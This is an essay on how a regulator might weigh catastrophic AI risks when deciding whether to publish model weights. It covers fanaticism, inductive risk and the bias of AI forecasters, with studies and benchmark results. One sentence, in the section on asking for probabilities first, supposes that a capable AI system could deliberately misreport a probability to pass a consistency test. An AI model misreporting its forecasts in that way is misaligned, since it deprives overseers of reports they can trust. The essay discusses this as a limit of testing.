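An institution can also decide that no benefit can make up for certain harms. Under this rule, called lexical priority, it compares its options by those harms first and considers everything else only to break ties, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. If catastrophe is one of those harms, a single catastrophe counts as worse than any number of outages. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes this as giving up the Archimedean property, which rules out infinitely large differences in value.

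If the regulator gives the catastrophe lexical priority, it ranks first at any probability above zero. If the regulator gives serious misuse the same priority and compares the two by expected loss, serious misuse ranks first when the catastrophe's probability is 0.001%. Lexical priority is hard to apply to spending because almost any action slightly changes the chance of a catastrophe, so two options almost never tie on that chance and other losses almost never affect the choice. The regulator would have to prefer a measure that cut the probability from 0.01% to 0.00999% over one that prevented every outage and all fraud. It could avoid this by ignoring very small changes, but it would then have to set a threshold.

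### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Expected loss gives sensible results for the four original entries. But suppose a staff member proposes a fifth, with a loss of a trillion and a probability of one in a billion. Its expected loss is 1,000, a hundred times that of the catastrophe. If a colleague argues that the probability should be a thousand times smaller, the proposer can reply that the loss might be a thousand times larger, which would keep the expected loss at 1,000.

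Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that tiny chances of extreme outcomes should prevail in the ranking. For bad outcomes, *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the claim that, however bad an outcome is, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) takes an example from Nick Bostrom, in which a 1% chance of a future with 10^52 happy lives makes a minuscule reduction in extinction risk worth far more than a billion lives today.

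The usual defence of expected value is that it works well over many decisions. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to take the option with the highest expected value if they thought about a whole series of choices. This is persuasive for outages and fraud but less so for the catastrophe, because even 1,000 decisions that each carried a 0.01% risk of one would have only about a 10% chance of causing at least one.

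Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 for heads on the first toss and doubles with every further toss. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, although three players in four win 4 or less. Another is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises an astronomical reward. Monton argues that people who follow expected value in such cases will very probably end up poor for no good reason. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces his remedy to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it for the St Petersburg game in 1714. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* discusses this rule as one of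 several in a tool that helps donors choose between charities.

A cut-off keeps the fifth entry off the regulator's list, but the regulator has to choose where to set it. If the cut-off is 0.005%, a catastrophe with a probability of 0.01% has an expected loss of 10, and one with a probability of 0.001% is left out. Whether the catastrophe is on the list then depends on a disagreement about its probability that nobody can settle. The result also depends on how the regulator describes the possibilities. If someone split a catastrophe at 0.01% into ten routes at 0.001% each, all ten would fall below the cut-off. Small risks also add up. The chance of a fatal crash on any one car journey is tiny, but people have good reason to wear seatbelts because they make thousands of journeys.

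Wilkinson (2022) makes a more abstract argument against ignoring tiny probabilities. He defends fanaticism with what he calls the Indology objection, which Russell examines. People who reject fanaticism may have to choose one option while they are unsure how well life went in ancient India, even though they know they would choose the other if they found out, whatever the answer. It seems absurd that facts about ancient India, which the choice cannot affect, should matter.

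Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every view about how to weigh small chances of huge payoffs has implausible consequences. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%, then offers further trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

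There are three ways to respond. Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless if they accept that the final ticket is better than the first. Someone who says that one of the trades was a mistake is timid, and must hold that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for the slight fall in probability from that trade. The third response is that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

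The argument also works for losses. If a certain loss of 1 becomes ten times larger and 0.1% less likely at each step, the expected loss grows by a factor of 9.99 each time. A regulator that ranks possibilities by expected loss and sets no upper limit on losses will therefore rank the last one far above the first, however unlikely it has become. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* adds that fanaticism would in practice mean pursuing tiny probabilities of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible.

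A regulator could set an upper limit on the loss it assigns to any outcome. If that limit is 1 million, a possibility with a probability below 0.0003% can never outrank serious misuse, so the limit works like a cut-off for probabilities. A company that counts only its own losses has such a limit, because it cannot lose more than it owns. A limit is harder to justify for harm to the public. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has one, because further years of suffering do not seem to matter less than earlier ones. A limit also makes distant events relevant, since a new catastrophe adds almost nothing if suffering elsewhere in history has already brought the total close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of value, but think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about losses. Regulators deal mostly with losses,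 so this counts against dropping the catastrophe from the list.

### What an institution can do meanwhile

The regulator has to act before philosophers settle the dispute. It can start by ranking a possibility only if someone has explained how it would happen, including who would do what, with which system, and what would have to go right for them. Suppose the catastrophe's 0.01% probability comes from a 10% chance that a dangerous group gets one of the most capable models without its safeguards, a 10% chance that the model then supplies the step the group lacks, and a 1% chance that the group then succeeds. Evaluators can test whether a model supplies a missing step, and security specialists can judge how easy the model is to steal. If a critic says the total should be 0.001%, the regulator can ask which of the three figures is ten times too high. The fifth entry has no such explanation,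 so it stays out of the ranking.

The nearest philosophical support for this comes from Smith, who argues in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that people are permitted to ignore a possibility if, given their evidence, it would take much more explaining than its opposite. His example is a choice between two grocery shops. The route to one passes some embassies, which slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car and so, indirectly, of causing a nuclear war. If shoppers included that risk in their calculation, it could outweigh differences in price and distance, but Smith thinks they are permitted to leave it out.

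On this view, a low probability is not enough to dismiss a risk. Even if building materials release little radon on average, a particular sample could release a lot without any special explanation, so the risk still counts. It may stop counting if someone has tested that sample thoroughly and found nothing. By the same reasoning, the regulator could not dismiss the catastrophe just because few models have ever given dangerous help. It would have a better case for doing so if skilled testers had removed the safeguards from the model in question, tried hard to get such help and failed.

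Two of Smith's critics, Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson, believe that the most extreme risks should always count. Smith replies that some extreme possibilities are safe to ignore, as the shopping example shows. A shopper can accept this more easily than an agency whose job is to prevent disasters. A possibility can also lack a mechanism only because nobody has thought of one yet, so the regulator should keep unexplained possibilities on a separate list and review them when new evidence arrives. Because a persuasive writer can invent a mechanism for almost anything, the regulator should also ask for evidence for each step in addition to a story.

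The regulator can also look for measures that are worth their cost on any reasonable estimate of the catastrophe's probability. A measure that cost 0.05 units and halved that probability would avoid 5 units of expected loss if the probability were 0.01%, and 0.5 units if it were 0.001%. Both amounts exceed the cost, so the regulator can adopt the measure without settling which estimate is right.

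In the release decision, publishing the weights had an expected loss of 3.00 and withholding them had one of 3.88. If publishing could also cause the catastrophe and withholding would prevent it, the expected loss from publishing would rise to 13.00 with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and to 4.00 with a 0.001% chance. The regulator should withhold the weights in both cases, so its decision would depend on whether the calculation should include the catastrophe at all. In the example, nobody has evidence that this model could supply the step a dangerous group lacks, so the calculation includes only serious misuse.

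## Keeping the stakes out of the probabilities

The action threshold and the ranking by expected loss both combine a probability with a loss, so they work only if the probability does not already include an allowance for the loss. But an official who would be blamed for calling a disaster unlikely may give a higher probability than the evidence supports. An AI forecaster may do the same if its training rewarded cautious answers or if the request describes what is at stake.

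### Counting caution twice

Suppose the evidence in the release decision supports a probability of 3%, but the forecaster doubles it to 6% for safety. The regulator compares 6% with its threshold of 3.85% and withholds the weights. The threshold is that low only because the regulator already counts a miss as 25 times as bad as a false alarm, so the doubling counts the same caution twice. At 3%, withholding the weights has an expected loss 0.88 units higher than publishing them. If the forecaster doubles every estimate, the regulator in effect withholds any model for which the evidence supports a probability of at least 1.92%. That threshold would be right if the regulator considered a miss 51 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 25.

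The regulator cannot undo the doubling, because a report of 6% could be a plain 6%, a doubled 3% or a tripled 2%. If the forecaster always doubled its estimates, a long record would show that about 3% of the events given 6% happened, and the regulator could halve each new figure. But a forecaster that inflates its estimates more when the stakes look higher will report 6% for many different estimates, and the regulator cannot use its record to tell them apart.

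Safety margins also multiply. If an analyst doubles 3%, the head of the unit doubles the result and a deputy minister doubles it again, the final figure is 24%. The same happens when people add margins to separate steps. The previous section calculated the probability of the catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of three steps, 10%, 10% and 1%. Doubling each of them raises the total from 0.01% to 0.08%, an eightfold increase.

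The problem is worse when one forecaster serves several users. The four advisers who disagreed about costs had thresholds from 1% to 9.1%, and each could compare a forecast of 3% with their own threshold. If the forecaster reports 6% instead, a user with the costs in the regulator's table switches from publishing to withholding, although neither the evidence nor those costs have changed. For other users, a false alarm may be the worse error. Suppose an emergency agency has a reserve fund it can spend only once, and regards spending it needlessly as three times as bad as failing to spend it in an emergency, so its threshold is 75%. If the evidence supports 40% and the forecaster reports 80%, the agency spends the fund when it should have kept it.

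### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists must weigh the consequences of such errors as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

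In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the people who act on those probabilities to weigh the consequences. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the vaccine than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. No single verdict of safe or unsafe can suit both of them, so the scientist should give them a probability and let each apply their own standard.

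Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 3%, and so must still consider the consequences of being wrong. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that giving an estimate does not require treating it as proven. A forecaster can report 3%, say how far new evidence might move it, and revise it later. Even if Rudner is right that reporting a number involves some judgement about error, a forecaster with several users has no reason to weigh errors by their consequences for one user rather than another.

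Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they must report their results. Suppose the regulator's reporting form offers only "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A forecaster whose estimate falls on the border has to pick one, and may reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm. The regulator can avoid most of this problem by accepting numbers and ranges.

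*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises an objection that is harder to avoid, because it concerns choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. Douglas argues that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. In one of the paper's cases, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for cancer. Over 14 years, three groups evaluated the slides and reached different results because they used different standards for a cancerous lesion. A strict standard avoids false positives but may miss real cancers, so it makes dioxin look safer.

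The same thing can happen with the regulator's forecast. Suppose it rests on 100 comparable releases, of which two clearly enabled serious harm and two more are borderline. Leaving out the borderline cases gives 2% and including them gives 4%, and these figures fall on opposite sides of the regulator's threshold. Counting each borderline case as half a case gives 3%. The statistics do not determine which figure is right.

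The forecaster can report all three figures with the rule behind each, so that users with different stakes can choose among them. It cannot do this for every choice, since a forecast may depend on hundreds. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) defends the argument from inductive risk against Brian MacGillivray, who holds that risk assessment can be free of values. The paper argues that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

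Douglas's argument therefore limits how neutral a forecast can be, but it does not justify doubling the final probability. Users can inspect and dispute a stated rule for borderline cases, but not an unstated multiplier. Higher stakes can also justify putting more work into a forecast. A regulator should pay for a more thorough investigation of a potentially lethal drug than of belt buckles, and then report the findings.

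### When a biased judgement is cheaper

Evolution may have built some caution into human judgement. According to error management theory, which Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle have applied to a wide range of biases, natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful of two errors when the other has done more harm over a long period. For example, people tend to hear an approaching sound as closer than it is. They make more mistakes as a result, but getting out of the way too early is less harmful than doing so too late.

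A bias of this kind can also help an institution that has to use the wrong decision rule. Suppose the law allows the regulator to withhold a model only if serious harm is more likely than not. A forecaster could compensate by multiplying the odds of harm by 25. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A 3% probability has odds of 3 to 97, which become 75 to 97, a probability of 44%, so the regulator publishes. A 4% probability becomes 51%, so it withholds. The 3.85% threshold would have led to the same decisions.

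The bias does no damage here because there is one user, one error stays 25 times as bad as the other, and nobody can change the rule. It may even be the more efficient policy for an animal that has no time to estimate a probability and weigh the consequences separately. A forecaster with several users cannot rely on these conditions, since the advisers would need four different multipliers. If the law changed and the regulator adopted the correct threshold, the regulator would have to withhold almost every model until the forecaster removed the bias.

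### Training a forecaster on unequal costs

Engineers often build the same bias into prediction systems. A system learns by adjusting itself to reduce a penalty for wrong predictions, called its loss function. Engineers can make this penalty larger for missing a disease than for a false alarm. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works better than training with an ordinary penalty and adjusting the predictions afterwards.

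They used two standard tasks. In one, neural networks looked for diseases in chest X-rays. In the other, a type of model called a vision transformer classified pictures from two public collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each experiment gave one class 99 times the weight of any other, except for one version of the X-ray task, which weighted every class by its rarity. The researchers trained one set of models with these weights. They trained the other set without them, then used a formula to apply the weights to its predictions. With only two classes, the formula multiplies the odds by 99. The researchers trained each version five times and judged both sets by the weighted penalty on new images, the measure the first set was trained to reduce.

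The models trained without weights did better on that measure in every experiment. The table gives their average advantage, along with the gain in a score that counts correct classifications, with more credit for the heavily weighted class.

| Class with extra weight | Reduction in weighted penalty | Gain in classification score |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
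| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (abnormal substance in the lung) | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| All X-ray classes, weighted by rarity | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

In every experiment but infiltration, the worst of the five models trained without weights had a lower weighted penalty than the best of the five trained with weights. The gains in classification were smaller, because a better probability changes the chosen class only if it crosses a threshold. The penalty for cats fell by a large percentage, but only from 0.033 to 0.024, and the models already classified almost every picture correctly.

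Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating a loss function's incentive for choosing an answer from its incentive for learning to tell cases apart. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning. Under a weight of 99 to 1, the best output is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of showing pneumonia, 99% for one with a 50% chance, and 99.9% for one with a 90% chance. These outputs are so close together that the system gains little from learning to tell the X-rays apart.

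Suppose that half of a set of X-rays show pneumonia, and a system at first gives all of them 50%. It then learns to sort them into two equal groups, with pneumonia in 90% of one and 10% of the other. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, this sorting reduces its expected loss by 53%. With a weight of 99 to 1, the same sorting reduces it by only 31%. Making all the weights larger would not help, because engineers would have to slow the training by the same factor to keep it stable.

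Weighted training did worse in the experiments, but the results don't prove that weaker incentives were the cause. The researchers did find evidence against one other explanation, a statistical result that unweighted estimates are more precise. If precision alone explained the difference, the unweighted models should have won even without the later adjustment for the stakes. But their raw predictions were significantly worse than those of the weighted models. Ignoring the stakes altogether was therefore a mistake, and the gain came from applying them after training.

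It is uncertain how far the result applies to forecasting. These systems sorted images into many classes, and earlier studies of two-class problems, such as harm or no harm, found little difference between the two methods. Autor and colleagues concede that weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so weighted training might sometimes be better. They did not test *Tailored Bayes*, which builds the action threshold into training. Even if weighted training were equally accurate, its output would suit only users with the same cost ratio. Other users would need to know the weights to reverse them.

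### When only the payoffs change

The wording of a request may also change the probability a language model gives. Yamin and colleagues, whose work on coherent decisions supplied the example of the student who had passed no courses, measured this in six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They took 10 cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as credit, hospital readmission, machine failure and spam, and described each in prose. For each case, they asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning actions or payoffs, and averaged the answers.

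In a fresh conversation, they gave the model the same evidence along with a decision to make, and asked for both a probability and an action. They used five pairs of costs for a false alarm and a miss: 10 and 1, 10 and 2, 1 and 1, 2 and 10, and 1 and 10. The corresponding thresholds for acting are 91%, 83%, 50%, 17% and 9%. Each pair appeared in eight framings, including an insurance policy, a bet, a choice between a flat fee and a contingent payment, and a bare ratio of losses. They made each request twice, for a total of 16,000 decisions per prompt style. The model's probability should not have changed with the costs or the framing, because the evidence was the same.

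It did not. When the models answered without showing any reasoning, their probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation between answers. When they reasoned step by step or saw worked examples first, the shift was 10 to 27 points. These figures measure only the size of the shift, not whether the models moved towards the more serious error. A forecast of 3% might also move less than one near 50%. But the regulator's forecast is less than one point below its threshold, so a far smaller shift could change the decision.

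Without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions also contradicted the probability given in the same answer, and larger models did barely better. Reasoning cut this share to 5% to 8% for the three best models, but it was still 15% to 50% for the others.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples that paired each model's original probability with the action that followed from it, whether or not that probability was accurate. After fine-tuning on short answers, the shift caused by payoffs fell to between 2 and 12 points. It stayed low when the researchers described the payoffs in unfamiliar ways but was two to three times as large on unfamiliar subjects.

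For decisions the pattern was reversed. The improvement carried over to new subjects, but the models that gave short answers still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of cases when the training examples had left out a whole type of payoff. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning gave the most consistent decisions overall, with errors below 2% for the three best models on familiar framings. But on unfamiliar types of payoff, three models did worse than they had when asked to reason step by step before fine-tuning.

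Fine-tuning also made the models better at detecting when a request left out one of the costs. Before fine-tuning, they correctly identified the missing cost, or that none was missing, in only 11% to 43% of short answers. Afterwards, the smallest Gemma model did so 85% of the time and the other five models at least 93% of the time. None of this makes a forecast accurate, since a model that gives 3% with and without payoffs is consistent even if the right figure is 10%.

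### What is known of frontier models

The most capable models seem to keep probabilities and payoffs apart much better, though the evidence is indirect. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for probabilities and decisions about four medical conditions in separate conversations. If a stated probability reflected everything the model had used, also knowing its decision would not help predict whether the patient was ill. Every model failed this test on every condition, but knowing the decision improved predictions of the illness by only about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15% for Llama. When told that their probabilities would be judged by a squared-error score, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed their answers about as much as they did between identical requests, while Llama changed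 its answers much more.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested newer models on kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Their instructions implied thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, each expressed as a probability, a pair of error costs or a bet. They then inferred the threshold each model had used from its answers. Of three models they compared in detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely. The framing made little difference in the strongest models, but weaker models often needed a higher probability to place a bet than to take an equivalent action.

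Neither study measures how far a frontier model's stated probability moves when only the costs of the two errors change. But *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of bias in language models' forecasts, found that adding one sentence of positive context raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and adding one negative sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. The added sentences did not describe the costs of errors, but the results show that a small change to a request can move a capable model's forecast by far more than the regulator's margin.

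### Asking for the probability first

The regulator should therefore ask for the probability before it mentions the stakes. The request should define the event and supply the evidence, but leave out the available actions, the costs and the threshold. It should go into a fresh conversation, because an earlier discussion of disaster could influence the answer. The regulator can ask several times and average the answers, as Yamin and colleagues did. Repeating the request also shows how much the answers vary by chance.

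Someone should then record the answers with the exact request, the evidence, the model's version and the date. The regulator should set the costs beforehand but use them only after the answers are recorded, when it should apply the threshold itself.

Even if the regulator doesn't tell the AI forecaster how bad each error would be, the wording of a question can reveal it. Asking whether publication would "enable serious harm", for example, suggests which error is worse. The regulator can also ask in neutral terms about the steps that would lead to harm, such as the probability that someone will post a copy of the model without its safeguards within a month, and check whether the answers fit the overall forecast. It should ask the forecaster's developer whether training gave extra weight to some errors. If the weight was 25 to 1 and the system reports 44%, dividing the odds by 25 recovers the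 3%, but it cannot restore anything the system failed to learn.

The regulator can test whether the stakes still influence the probability by repeating the request with the stakes included, once with the miss as the worse error and once with the false alarm. If the two sets of answers differ by more than repeated answers to the same request do, the stakes are affecting the probability. Passing the test does not rule out deliberate misreporting, since a capable system could give the same distorted figure every time.

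An official who still thinks a 3% risk is too high should express that view in the table of costs. If the official can justify raising the cost of a miss from 100 to 150, the threshold falls to 2.6% and the regulator withholds the weights. The recorded forecast stays at 3%, so critics can dispute the new cost without guessing what the forecaster thought.

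## Testing an AI forecaster where the decision turns

The regulator's forecast of 3% is less than one percentage point below its action threshold of 3.85%, so its decision depends on whether harm follows about 3% of the time when this AI forecaster gives a forecast of 3%. A good average record doesn't show this, because most of the forecasts behind it may lie far from the threshold, where even a large error wouldn't change the decision. The regulator withholds the weights if the forecast is 60% when it should be 80%, as it would with the correct forecast, but if the forecast is 3% when it should be 6%, the regulator lets the developer publish a model that it should have withheld.

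### Scores for probabilities and ranges

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. A single forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 if no harm follows and 0.9409 if it does. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 3% expects a score of 0.0291 from reporting 3% and 0.0300 from reporting 6%. These expected scores differ by only 0.0009, but reporting 6% instead of 3% is enough to reverse the regulator's decision.

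Suppose two AI forecasters, A and B, assess the same 1,000 models, and we later learn the effects of publishing each one. The figures are invented.

| | Share that proved harmful | Forecast by A | Forecast by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 models | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 200 models | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 100 models | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| **Brier score** | | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| **Regulator's loss at a 3.85% threshold** | | 1,620 | 2,900 |

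B has the slightly better Brier score, but a regulator that followed B would lose 1,280 units more than one that followed A. A's only mistake is to assign 35% to models that prove harmful half the time, and the regulator would withhold those models at either 35% or 50%. B assigns 3% where 10% is right, its only mistake, and this leads the regulator to publish 200 models that it should withhold, 20 of them harmful. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, a common summary of calibration, is also nearly the same for both, at 1.5 points for A and 1.4 for B. Murphy diagrams would reveal the difference because they show the loss at each threshold.

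For a forecast of a quantity, the matching measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(z) is the stated probability that the quantity will be z or less, and y is its actual value, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y, and 0 otherwise. This amounts to the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, as Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, explain.

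The forecast of demand for the testing laboratory gave 40% to 10 places, 30% to 20, 20% to 30 and 10% to 60. Suppose 20 models turn out to need a place. Between 10 and 20 places, the gap between F and the truth is 0.4, which adds 0.4² × 10, or 1.6. Between 20 and 30 the gap is 0.3, which adds 0.9, and between 30 and 60 it is 0.1, which adds 0.3. The CRPS is therefore 2.8. If the forecast had given its last 10% to 200 places instead of 60, the CRPS would have been 4.2. The Brier score for a single threshold, by contrast, does not depend on how far the tail extends beyond that threshold. On whether more than 25 models would need a place, both forecasts give 30%, so both get a Brier score of 0.09.

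The pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for each unit it is below. If someone plans on that quantile and regards a shortage as nine times as bad as a surplus of the same size, the pinball loss is proportional to the damage they suffer from bad forecasts.

### The record against human forecasters

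ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were exceptionally accurate. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

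For Cassi's system, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data give little reason to think that either the system or the superforecasters are better, but they don't show that the two are equally good. The July claim of parity also compares the system with forecasts that the superforecasters made two years earlier, in 2024, mostly on different questions. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment that the institute says grows less reliable over time. The institute promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles.

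Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services and so has a stake in the result, makes further objections in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. It criticises questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, because decision-makers usually need forecasts about new situations with little data. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, which suggests that the model was mostly repeating them.

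Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how much forecasters add to market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent price for each market question, so an entrant can score well by submitting it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Always answering 50% scores 50, and copying the price scores 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, and notes that the superforecasters had the price too.

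This matters to the regulator because no market is likely to offer a price on whether one unpublished model would enable serious harm. Without a price, systems that gather their own evidence may do much better than the baseline models, but a high score on questions that come with prices cannot show how much better. Dominus also found that half the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%. The benchmark therefore includes many improbable events, but mostly ones where traders already had little doubt about the outcome.

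Metaculus has more recent human forecasts and hides them from the AI systems. In spring 2026, it compared ten professional forecasters with a team of leading AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team's average score against the professionals was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where 0 would mean equal performance, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, and the difference was again not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system in summer, compared with nine in spring.

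The professionals were still slightly ahead both times, but the AI systems had nearly caught up, and they cost far less. For an ordinary short-term question, an institution has good reason to take the AI systems' forecasts as seriously as those of skilled people. It should be more careful with tournament ranks. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one AI system ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who had answered most of the questions.

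Nearly all these questions resolve within months. Those in the spring comparison concerned events between January and May 2026, whereas harm from published weights might take years to appear. Events further in the future are harder to forecast. In a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell which events would happen about as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that research concentrates on short-term questions because scientists don't want to wait decades for results.

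The regulator is also asking a conditional question, about what would happen if the developer published the weights. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before the article. Even an accurate answer can mislead the regulator, who wants to know what publishing this model would cause. If regulators mostly let developers publish models that look safe, then publication is itself evidence of safety, and a forecaster that takes this into account will give a lower probability of harm. To test forecasts of what an action would cause, researchers at the institute use a strategy game that they can restart from a saved position with only one thing changed.

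### Where more capable models forecast worse

Merrill and colleagues used Freeciv, a game in which players build rival empires, to test forecasts that give a whole range instead of a single probability. They had AI players start many games, froze each game partway through, and gave language models a written report on the state of the world. The models then forecast quantities such as an empire's treasury or population at several later points, giving five quantiles for each, from the 10% quantile to the 90%.

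The study covered 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured their capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests. For each type of series, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between a model's capability and the quality of its forecasts. A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecast better, and −1 would mean that it always forecast worse.

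In the simulated world, the correlation between a model's capability and its forecasting performance was +0.67 for the shortest-range forecasts and −0.42 for the longest, so more capable models tended to do worse at the longest range. The correlation declined only for quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), and only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself. More capable models still tended to do better at forecasting the number of technologies, which can't fall, and an overall score with an upper limit.

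The damage came from the upper tail of the forecasts. For quantities that often fall, the correlation for the 90% quantile went from +0.78 at the shortest range to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10% quantile hardly changed. More capable models were better at noticing rapid growth and raised their upper estimates to follow it, so those estimates were far too high when a war or conquest ended the growth.

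A game has many features that could produce such a result, so the researchers also generated 50 artificial epidemics from a standard model of infection. Cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. The language models saw 60 steps of the rise, without labels, and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. As a control, the researchers generated series that grew linearly and then dropped in the same way. The table gives the correlation for both sets of artificial series and several real series, at long range or across all the ranges tested.

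| Series | Correlation between capability and forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Simulated world, longest range | −0.42 |
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| US influenza, modern | +0.14 (not significant) |
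| US influenza, 1919–1951 | +0.22 (not significant) |

The usual advantage of capable models reverses only when growth accelerates and then breaks. The straight-line control shows that a sudden drop alone is not enough. The influenza results fit this explanation, because even the steepest flu epidemics in the historical data rose much less sharply than the worst measles outbreaks. The historical flu test included only seven models, though, so its result is weak evidence.

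Measles is the most useful of the real examples because Merrill and colleagues included every US season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data, 1,339 state-level series in all, whether or not the outbreak was severe. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data knowing that the growth trend had broken, so those cases can't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. For measles, they gave each model the first 12 weeks of each series. More capable models did better at two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64, but the advantage had gone by eight weeks, and they did worse than less capable models at 16 and 20 weeks.

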